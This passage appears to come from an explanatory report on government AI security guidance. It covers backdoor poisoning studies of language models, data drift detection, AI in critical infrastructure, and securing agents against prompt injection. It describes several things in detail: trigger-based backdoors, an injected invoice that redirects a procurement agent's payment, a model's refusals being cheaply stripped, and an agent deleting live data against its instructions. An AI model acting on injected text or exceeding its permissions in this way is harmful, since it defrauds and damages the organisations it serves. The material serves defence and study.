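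3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. But three models trained on the same web crawl have all read the same poison, and the chance may stay close to 10%. An ensemble helps only if the attacker hasn't reached the data behind most of the models.

### Adding clean data to outnumber the poison

The remaining remedy is to add clean data, including slightly altered copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies took this advice almost word for word from OWASP, including the condition that there must be only a few poisoned samples.

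Adding clean data helps the spam filter when the poisoned emails rely on words that also occur in clean ones. If an attacker has put false labels on emails about lotteries, every correctly labelled lottery email pushes the weight of "lottery" back. But the attacker could instead use "zyxomat", a made-up word that no honest email contains. Training changes a word's weight only when the word occurs, so adding a million clean emails, or altered copies of them, leaves the weight of "zyxomat" unchanged. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the word or phrase that sets it off a trigger.

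The weights in a language model are less specialized. Each responds to many words, so training on clean text might gradually remove a backdoor. Five months after the agencies published their advice, researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported what was then the largest test of this question.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

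The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between at each step, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

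The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The right-hand column gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison's share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
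| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

If the amount of poisoned data stays the same, a training set 20 times larger cuts its share to a twentieth. The largest model tested was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, yet the attack on it was at least as strong.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution, so this comparison alone doesn't refute the agencies' advice. The experiments at a fixed model size are better evidence. At each of the two smaller sizes, models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, even when one trained on four times as much text as another. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made the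 model answer harmful requests.

The agencies' advice fails even with their proviso. By any ordinary standard, 250 poisoned documents are few, so the advice implies that outnumbering them with clean data should work. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed even in the models trained on the least text, so extra clean data wasn't needed.

Clean data may help more when a model is trained on it after being poisoned than when it is mixed in with the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences. The agencies note that adding data during training can't help a model that is already trained, but they don't mention OWASP's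 suggestion to fine-tune such a model on clean data.

The results also suggest a better use for ensembles, which is to split the training data at random between the models. With five models, 250 poisoned documents become about 50 per model, half the number that failed. The team didn't test this, and each model would learn from only a fifth of the data. An attacker could respond by planting 1,250 documents. At the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, that would mean posting on roughly 960,000 pages instead of 190,000.

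### Limits of the study and the 2026 follow-ups

The largest model in the study was small by leading AI companies' standards, and the behaviour tested, writing gibberish, is simple and fairly harmless. The team also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the original training text survive the later training that makes a language model a safe assistant. Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must choose their poisoned data first and defenders can then inspect the data and the model. That is true, but defenders still need to know what to look for.

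*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a more harmful backdoor, which made an AI agent leak its user's credentials. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The usual measure of training progress gave no warning, since four runs with almost identical scores produced backdoors with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

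Clean data also made compromised models harder to catch in these runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the compromised models often misbehaved on ordinary requests too. When clean examples were at least as numerous, 31 of 36 compromised models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. A company that follows the advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones could therefore end up hiding a backdoor instead of removing it.

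Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models' original training text, and it survived later training that used only clean data to turn the models into agents. But it needed far more poison than the gibberish attack. In one set of runs, they cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, still ten times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. The share of test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so these runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text made the difference.

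Dilution is more promising against poison that makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the training text and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. If a were 1, cutting the share to a twentieth would cut the damage to a twentieth; if a were 0.5, the damage would fall to a little under a quarter. The agencies' advice is therefore reasonable for general damage, but general damage is also the kind that ordinary testing is most likely to reveal.

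### How a statistical test detects drift

A model can also get worse without an attacker if live data stops resembling the training data, which is called data drift. When spammers start selling new products, for example, an old filter may miss their emails because its training data didn't include the new words. The agencies describe drift as natural and expected, and tell operators to compare live data with training data and update their models regularly.

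One common comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose a delivery company's model predicts fuel use from the length of each trip, and the trips in its training data are spread evenly between 0 and 50 miles. Let F(x) be the share of training trips with a recorded length of x or less, and G(x) the same share for live trips. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

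Now a supplier starts sending distances in kilometres. The same trips run from 0 to 80.5, and the largest gap is at x = 50. All the training trips are at or below 50, but only 50/80.5, or 62%, of the live ones are, so D is about 0.38. With 100 trips in each sample, chance alone would push D above

1.36 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.19

only about 5% of the time, so the company has good reason to think its data has changed.

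Small changes are much harder to detect. If every trip gets 4% longer, so that the longest trips grow from 50 to 52 miles, D is only about 0.04, and the company needs roughly 2,500 trips in each sample to detect the change. It can't simply make the test more sensitive, because that would cause more false alarms. At the 5% level, a company that tests 20 unrelated measurements every day can already expect about one false alarm a day.

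*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) shows that drift can go undetected in small samples. The researchers artificially raised the proportion of male patients in a set of chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their method detected no change with samples of 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with samples of 4,000. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 images.

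The researchers also found that a model's accuracy can stay stable while its data drifts. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020, the overall performance score of their X-ray model barely changed, but a method that compared the images and the model's outputs detected the shift after a delay. The agencies cite this research and recommend monitoring inputs as well as outputs.

### Telling drift from an attack

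An alarm shows that the data has changed but not why. The agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack because attackers often want to manipulate a model quickly and significantly.

The agencies' first example of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight. A company merger, another of their examples, can also change data suddenly, as can new equipment. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged a sudden change to images from another manufacturer's machines, with no attacker involved.

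An attacker can poison data slowly. Someone with a few email accounts could click "not spam" on ten spam messages a day for a year. A backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in image classifiers that worked at least 96.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, so an operator who watched only accuracy would probably have missed the backdoors.

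A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the rule can tell an operator. Suppose that 1% of the changes operators notice come from attacks, that 80% of attacks cause abrupt change, and that 20% of innocent causes do too. Out of 1,000 changes:

| Cause | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

The chance that an abrupt change is an attack is 8/206, or about 4%. For a gradual change it is 2/794, or about 0.25%. Abrupt changes are therefore about 15 times more likely to be attacks in this example, which supports the rule that they are more suspicious. But an operator who concludes that an abrupt change is probably an attack will be wrong 96% of the time. With these detection rates, a fifth of all changes would have to be attacks for an abrupt change to have an even chance of being one.

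Mistaking an attack for drift is more dangerous than the reverse. The agencies recommend correcting drift by regularly retraining the model on the latest data, but if an attacker caused the change, that data is poisoned. The rule that gradual change suggests drift is also public, so an attacker can read it and poison the data more slowly. Operators should therefore check new data before retraining as carefully after a gradual change as after a sudden one.

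The pattern of a change is often better evidence of its cause than its speed. In the delivery example, the average trip rises from 25 to about 40.2, a ratio of 1.609, which is the number of kilometres in a mile. If the provenance record shows that every affected trip came from one supplier after a software update, the company can be fairly sure that the update switched the units from miles to kilometres. A burst of "not spam" clicks from a few new accounts, all on messages advertising the same product, would be much harder to explain as an accident.

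## Buying AI and using it in critical infrastructure

Most organisations that use AI never see its training data, so they can't search it for poisoned examples or compare it with live data. They have to judge the supplier instead. Three joint documents help them do this.

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), led by Australia's centre, is the most general. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, one of its signatories, it covers AI hosted by the organisation using it or by someone else. Much of the advice is questions for managers about their own organisation, such as whether it can trial the system first, who has privileged access, and what staff will do if something goes wrong.

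The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* in October 2025. In March 2026 the NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea co-signed an expanded version. The Australian centre's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance. CISA did not sign this document, but it and the Australian centre led the third, the December 2025 principles for operational technology.

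### Questions for the supplier

Suppose a water utility wants to buy a model that recommends how much chlorine to add to drinking water. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* contains the co-sealed supply chain text, with ten "key questions" about data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Together with the rest of that text and the vendor advice from CISA and its partners, they give the utility plenty to ask:

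- **Data handling:** Where did the training data come from, and how does the supplier check it for tampering? Which of the utility's own data will the supplier see, will it train other models on that data, and will any of it go abroad?
- **Model origin:** Who built the model and the parts inside it? How does the supplier know that nobody has altered the file or hidden malware in it? Who owns the supplier, and could that change?
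- **Access:** Who can reach the data, the model and the hardware? Can the system run on site without a constant internet connection, and can the utility switch the AI features off?
- **Incident reporting:** Will the supplier, and its own suppliers, report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them? Will it also warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice?

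The last question is the most valuable addition for a water utility. Ordinary vulnerability reports cover flaws that an attacker could exploit, but a model that recommends too little chlorine after heavy rain is dangerous even without an attacker.

Many of the key questions begin "How do you ensure", so they are easy to answer with general reassurance. The agencies' suggested contract terms are more useful because the utility can enforce them. They include limits on using customer data for training, a right to audit the supplier, and requirements for keeping the service going. However, the agencies set no deadline for reporting incidents, so a supplier could spend a week confirming a fault and still claim to have reported it on discovery. The utility should set a deadline in hours in the contract.

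### What an AI bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. It is most useful when one of those components turns out to be dangerous. In 2024, according to the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency mining software too. A company with an up-to-date SBOM could search it for that library instead of inspecting every computer.

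An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the model and its data. The one for the dosing model might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example | What the utility still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, developer and hash | Whether training gave it a hidden behaviour |
| Base model | A free forecasting model from another company | How that company trained it |
| Training data | Six years of readings from four treatment works | Whether the sensors were accurate |
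| Software | Each library and its version | Which flaws nobody has found yet |
| Known limitations | Not tested on floodwater | How hard the supplier looked for others |

The agencies have not settled what the list must contain. In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that the minimum contents for AI were the same as for any other software, and pointed to a G7 working group's paper for possible additions. A supplier could meet that minimum without mentioning training data. Three months later, the supply chain document told organisations to require an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, and to prefer models whose documentation lists data sources and known limitations. It also described AIBOMs as still "emerging", so two suppliers may provide very different lists.

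Even a complete list covers only the product. The utility couldn't learn from it who can log in to the supplier's servers, how quickly the supplier reports a fault, or whether the model recommends the right dose. The supplier also writes the list itself, and a buyer usually can't tell when an entry is missing.

### Why operational technology needs its own advice

An AI system's mistake at a water treatment plant can change what thousands of people drink within the hour, whereas someone can often correct an office chatbot's mistake before it does harm. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety in critical infrastructure.

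The equipment also lasts much longer than the AI. If a plant keeps a pump controller for 20 years and the AI supplier replaces its model every 18 months, the controller will outlast 13 models, and engineers will have to test each one with the controller. Older equipment often lacks computing power and standard data formats, and an AI system may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing. The agencies also say that international technical standards for AI are mostly aligned with office-type IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require.

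A water utility can't shut down every time an AI system fails, because people still need water. Each AI system also adds new ways for the plant to fail, and engineers have to plan for those failures before connecting the system.

The agencies place AI on the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks that runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They note that these models can invent plausible answers and that engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different replies. Developers can reduce the randomness, but the risk of invented answers is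 enough to justify the advice.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, *understand AI*, operators should learn how AI can fail and agree with the manufacturer, equipment supplier and installer on who is responsible for what. Most of the safeguards concern staff. Staff who rely on a model may lose the skill to run the plant without it, so the agencies want them to practise checking its output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. The agencies also want written procedures for when the output is wrong.

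The second principle is to *consider AI use in the OT (operational technology) domain*. An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If it chooses AI, it should keep control of its data, especially network diagrams and other engineering records that would help an attacker. It should also be careful with short-lived measurements such as pressure and flow, because a model trained on them may retain some of that information. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the plant's network. They also want operators to limit AI that controls equipment without human involvement, and to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

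The agencies illustrate the business case with a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure would usually be worse, but none of the success measures counts missed failures directly, so an operator who copied this example would have a poor basis for deciding whether the model was safe.

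The third principle, *establish AI governance and assurance frameworks*, calls for commitment from senior managers, clear roles, regular audits and security controls that fit the plant's existing ones. Testing should begin on equipment built for testing and become gradually more realistic, for example by connecting the model to a real controller that isn't running the plant. Operators should test the model in production only after these steps. They should also decide in advance how bad its results must get before the plant goes back to a system without AI.

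The fourth principle is to *embed oversight and failsafe practices*. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They should know what a safe state looks like, and add AI failures and attacks to their emergency plans. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A model that checks a pump every minute and is wrong 0.1% of the time still raises about 43 false alarms a month. If one real fault occurs that month, staff tired of false alarms may well ignore it.

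### A chlorine dose, step by step

The agencies don't work through a case in which the model affects a physical process, so the water utility can serve as an example. The plant is invented, and so are its numbers, except for the health guideline.

The works treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. Chlorine kills germs, but organic matter in the water uses some of it up, and the utility wants 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L) left when the water leaves the tank. The model predicts how much the organic matter will use and recommends

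dose = predicted use + 0.8

On an ordinary day, the predicted chlorine use is 1.2 mg/L, so the model recommends a dose of 2.0 mg/L. At that dose, which equals 2 grams per cubic metre, the pump adds 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour.

| Decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| What dose to suggest | The model |
| Whether to use a dose between 1.5 and 3.0 mg/L | The operator on duty |
| Whether to go outside that range | A senior engineer; the controller refuses anyone else |
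| Whether to stop the outflow if less than 0.5 mg/L of chlorine is left | A fixed rule in a separate safety controller |
| Whether to use the model again after a failure | An engineer, after testing it |

The model's server receives copies of the sensor readings over a one-way link. This fits the agencies' advice, but the model's recommendation can't return over that link. The operator has to type it in, which also makes a person look at it. To automate this step, a utility would need a second channel that accepts only one number within the permitted range.

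Now suppose a faulty sensor makes the model predict that the organic matter will use up 6.0 mg/L of chlorine, when it will really use 1.2. The model recommends a dose of 6.8 mg/L, which would leave 5.6 mg/L in the water, above the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5. The controller blocks that dose. Even the highest dose the operator can set, 3.0 mg/L, would leave only 1.8 mg/L, which customers might taste but which is well below the guideline value.

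A less dramatic error is more dangerous. A storm washes soil into the river, and the organic matter uses up 2.6 mg/L of chlorine. The model's training data included no such storm, and it still recommends 2.0 mg/L. The operator approves that dose because it is within the limits and the same as yesterday's. The organic matter uses up all the chlorine, and germs may survive. Neither the fixed limits nor the human approval caught the error, because both only checked whether the dose looked reasonable.

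Only a measurement of the treated water reveals this error. If water takes half an hour to pass through the tank, 500 cubic metres will have received too little chlorine before the first of it reaches the sensor at the outlet. The safety controller must therefore be able to stop the water at the outlet. Its sensor must be separate from those that feed the model, or one fault could give both the model and the controller wrong readings. The correct dose is now 3.4 mg/L, above the normal limit, so a senior engineer has to decide whether to allow it or take in less river water until the storm passes.

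If the model goes offline, the controller, which doesn't need AI, keeps adding chlorine at the last approved dose, in proportion to the flow. At 1,200 cubic metres an hour, that is 2.4 kilograms of chlorine an hour. Staff then test water samples and set the dose themselves, which they can do only if they have kept in practice. Running one shift a month without the model would be a simple way to ensure this.

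The agencies advise caution about letting a model set the dose directly, because problems can grow before anyone notices, but they don't forbid it. They recommend safety thresholds, other sensors and points at which a person can step in. For this utility, automatic dosing would save an operator a few seconds of typing, which hardly seems worth the extra risk. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the principles on to American water utilities the day after publication, with a warning that attackers increasingly target such control systems.

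### Chinese open-weight models

None of the three documents tells buyers to avoid suppliers from a particular country, though politicians in the United States have pressed for that. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published a report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The chairmen compared these models to the Chinese company Huawei's equipment, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

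The companies use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen had acknowledged these advantages in the July letter covered by the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) puts the models' capabilities at 90% of an American model's, at a lower price.

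Downloading a model also gives a company more control than renting one. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

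The chairmen's other concerns go beyond the comparison with Huawei, and some have little to do with the buyer's security. They object that Chinese developers copied American models through distillation, which harms the American developers, not Airbnb's guests. They also warn about the hacking abilities of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that, according to the report, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is alarming, but criminals can download the model whether or not American companies use it.

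Hidden behaviour is a concern for buyers. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because few testers would think to include such subjects. The finding matters much more for a programming tool than for a summary of a call about a lost key. Poisoned web data can also cause hidden behaviour, so American models may have it too.

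The remaining concern is dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but it might not get the next version. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model is far easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of masts.

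Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. With an accurate AIBOM, customers could have known on the first day. The chairmen recommend AIBOMs and a standard for recording where models come from. This is probably the most useful of their 12 recommendations because it would help buyers regardless of their views on China.

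They would also bar Chinese models from the federal government's own computers, contractors' work for the government and the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure, with few exceptions for government use. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower upfront cost. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but companies that gave up the cheaper models would probably pay more.

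The joint guidance treats a supplier's country as one risk among several. In the supply chain document, the agencies advise buyers to consider who owns and influences a supplier, and to know whether their own data goes abroad. CISA and its partners warn infrastructure operators that foreign companies are subject to foreign laws and may have to follow orders that go against the customer's interests. They name no country, so the warning, read literally, applies to a New Zealand utility that buys from a Californian company as much as to an American utility that buys from a company in Beijing.

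American agencies are blunter when they act without the other Five Eyes countries, as the NSA and its American partners were in their September advisory on distillation. In October the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

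Applying the joint guidance's questions for buyers to Airbnb's arrangement gives mixed results. The data stays in the United States, and Alibaba needs no access to the servers. But Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba, so Alibaba has no contractual duty to report flaws or answer questions about the training data. Users of most free American models also lack such an agreement with the developer. For the water utility's safety decisions, the model's country of origin should hardly matter, since the agencies' advice rules out all language models.

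## Securing AI agents: the 2026 guidance

The water works model could only suggest a dose for an operator to type in, whereas an AI agent can enter the dose itself. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies describe an agent as a language model connected to software tools, outside data, a memory and a planning routine. Ordinary software runs these parts in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far, and the model returns a request such as "open invoice 4417". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back, until the model returns a message that the task is finished. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task.

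By the time anyone notices a mistake, an agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email. Long tasks also give it more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, the chance that it completes 50 steps without an error is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so about four tasks in ten include at least one wrong action, and the agent builds its later steps on the result.

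Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a company whose agent deleted live business data while trying to fix a problem. The agent's standing instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands. The agencies' most useful controls are restrictions in the surrounding software. Like the refund limit described earlier, these apply even when the model does not follow its instructions.

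### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Class | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity | A procurement agent with broad rights approves an attacker's payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation makes insecure choices before launch | A customer support agent relies on permissions from start-up, and an attacker moves from it to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
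| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its developers or operators did not intend | An update agent installs a patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because a user outside the IT team asked for both |
| Structure | A fault in one part spreads to the others | Agents replan until computing resources run short, accept one another's invented results and pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, it goes wrong, and each log holds only part of the story |

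The classes overlap, and the firewall example arguably belongs under privilege instead. The update agent did what a user asked, but it had the right to delete logs and the user did not. A company that sees this as bad behaviour may try to train the model to be more suspicious, when it could take away the agent's right to delete logs. The agencies do recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

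Some of the structural risks are new to people who know ordinary software. An agent chooses its tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents pick persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can therefore make a malicious tool more likely to be chosen by describing it persuasively. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. The agencies want organisations to write tool descriptions in a standard, neutral format and to let agents use only approved versions of approved tools.

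Investigating an agent is also harder than investigating a normal program. The same prompt can lead to different actions, so an investigator can't rerun it to see what happened. The logs are long and repetitive. Agents may also act faster than people can review their actions. NCSC-UK repeated this concern in its shorter summary of the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

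### Why filters can't stop prompt injection

An agent that reads email will eventually read a message from an attacker. The agencies give the example of a phishing message with hidden instructions that get an agent to download malware. They recommend validating and cleaning every input, filtering out malicious instructions and setting a clear order of priority among instructions. They say input controls can "partially mitigate" the common risks to such systems, but don't explain why the protection is partial.

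In a December 2025 NCSC-UK post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains the problem by comparing it with SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website has a box for finding a supplier, and its program builds a command by joining "find the supplier called" to whatever the visitor types. A visitor can type a name followed by a command, and the database will run the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

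A language model has no equivalent of those two channels. At each step it calculates

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The operator's instructions may be tokens 1 to 400 and a supplier's email tokens 401 to 900, but they all go into the same calculation. Developers can put tags around the email, or train the model to give priority to the operator. Both change the probabilities, and both are worth doing. Neither creates a boundary that the email can't cross, and David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely.

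Filters have the further weakness that attackers can reword a message endlessly. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails. If an attacker sends 100 different versions, and the filter's chances of catching each are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

and one may be enough. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

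The more useful comparison is with a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants developers to assume that an attack will succeed and to limit what it can achieve. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing:

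rights while reading a text = agent's rights ∩ author's rights

where ∩ means "only what both have". A stranger has no right to make payments from the company's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email has none either.

The rule is safe but makes agents less useful, because dealing with messages from outsiders is much of what companies want them for. A company can recover some of the usefulness by splitting the work. One agent reads the supplier's email and may only fill in a form with an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software then compares the form with the purchase order. A malicious email can still put a false amount on the form, but the software will detect the mismatch, and nothing written in the email can change how it checks.

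If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. The history of SQL injection is discouraging because websites were still being breached for about a decade before safer defaults became common, even though a complete remedy existed.

### The procurement agent, step by step

The agencies' procurement scenario is their best illustration of how small decisions add up, but the matching controls are in lists spread over ten pages. The scenario is also abstract, so the tool, the invoice and the sums below are invented.

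An organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the agent's decisions. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools, which turns PDF invoices into text, and makes it add a sentence to an invoice saying that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent changes the contract and approves a payment of £48,000. The payment looks legitimate in the log because the agent was authorised to approve it.

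| Step | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gets broad access | Least privilege, with a separate identity for each agent | One agent reads invoices, another edits contracts and a third requests payments, each with its own key |
| The organisation checks permissions only at launch | Authorisation of every request | A central service outside the agents decides on each action at the moment of the request |
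| The attacker takes over the invoice tool | Allow list of verified tools and versions | Blocks an altered version, though not a tool that was already malicious when the organisation approved it |
| The attacker uses the agent's access | Short-lived credentials for a single task | The tool holds a pass that opens invoice 4417 for ten minutes and nothing else |
| The agent changes the bank details and approves the payment | Human approval of high-impact actions | An employee rings the supplier on the number in the original contract |
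| The log looks normal | Separate identities and signed commands, in logs that agents can't alter | Investigators can trace the new bank details to the invoice tool |

These controls don't all work against the same attack. In the agencies' account, the attacker both inherits the agent's privileges and sends it carefully worded requests. Short-lived credentials help with stolen access because a stolen key might expire in ten minutes, while a permanent one may work for a year. Short-lived credentials don't stop the carefully worded requests, because the agent carries those out with its own valid key.

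Authorising every request leaves a similar gap if the central service checks only the caller's identity. The procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, so its request would pass. The service also needs to check details such as where the new account number came from, and refuse any change of bank details that rests only on the text of an invoice. This enforces the rule about the author's rights through software that doesn't interpret natural language.

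Human approval is the control most likely to save the £48,000, provided the employee sees the right information. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "payment to regular supplier", the employee may approve the payment without checking. Showing the old and new account numbers side by side gives them a reason to phone the supplier. If only payments above £10,000 need approval, an attacker can have the agent make five payments of £9,600. The organisation should therefore apply the threshold to each supplier's total over a week or so, and require approval for every change of bank details, whatever the amount. The agencies rightly insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

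Asking a person to approve everything would fail for a different reason. At two minutes each, approving 400 invoices a day would take more than 13 hours, and people who have to approve that many stop reading them. If only 5% need approval, the work takes 40 minutes.

The agencies' advice on clean records contains a minor technical error. They recommend mutual TLS, a method by which both ends of a connection prove their identity, "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that no sender can later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS doesn't achieve this, because both ends share the same secret keys once the connection is open, so a recording of the traffic can't prove to an outsider which of them sent a given message. A signature on each command can provide that proof, and the agencies recommend such signatures in a different list.

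If the organisation could make only one of these changes, it should probably separate the right to read invoices from the right to pay them. That works even when the model is tricked. NCSC-UK has since published similar interim advice, after several incidents with AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organisations to give each agent a distinct identity, to include every key and logged-in session the agent can reach when assessing possible damage, and to be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and the model. NCSC-UK also warned against relying only on the safeguards built into a model. It is still writing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

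### Ideas from alignment research

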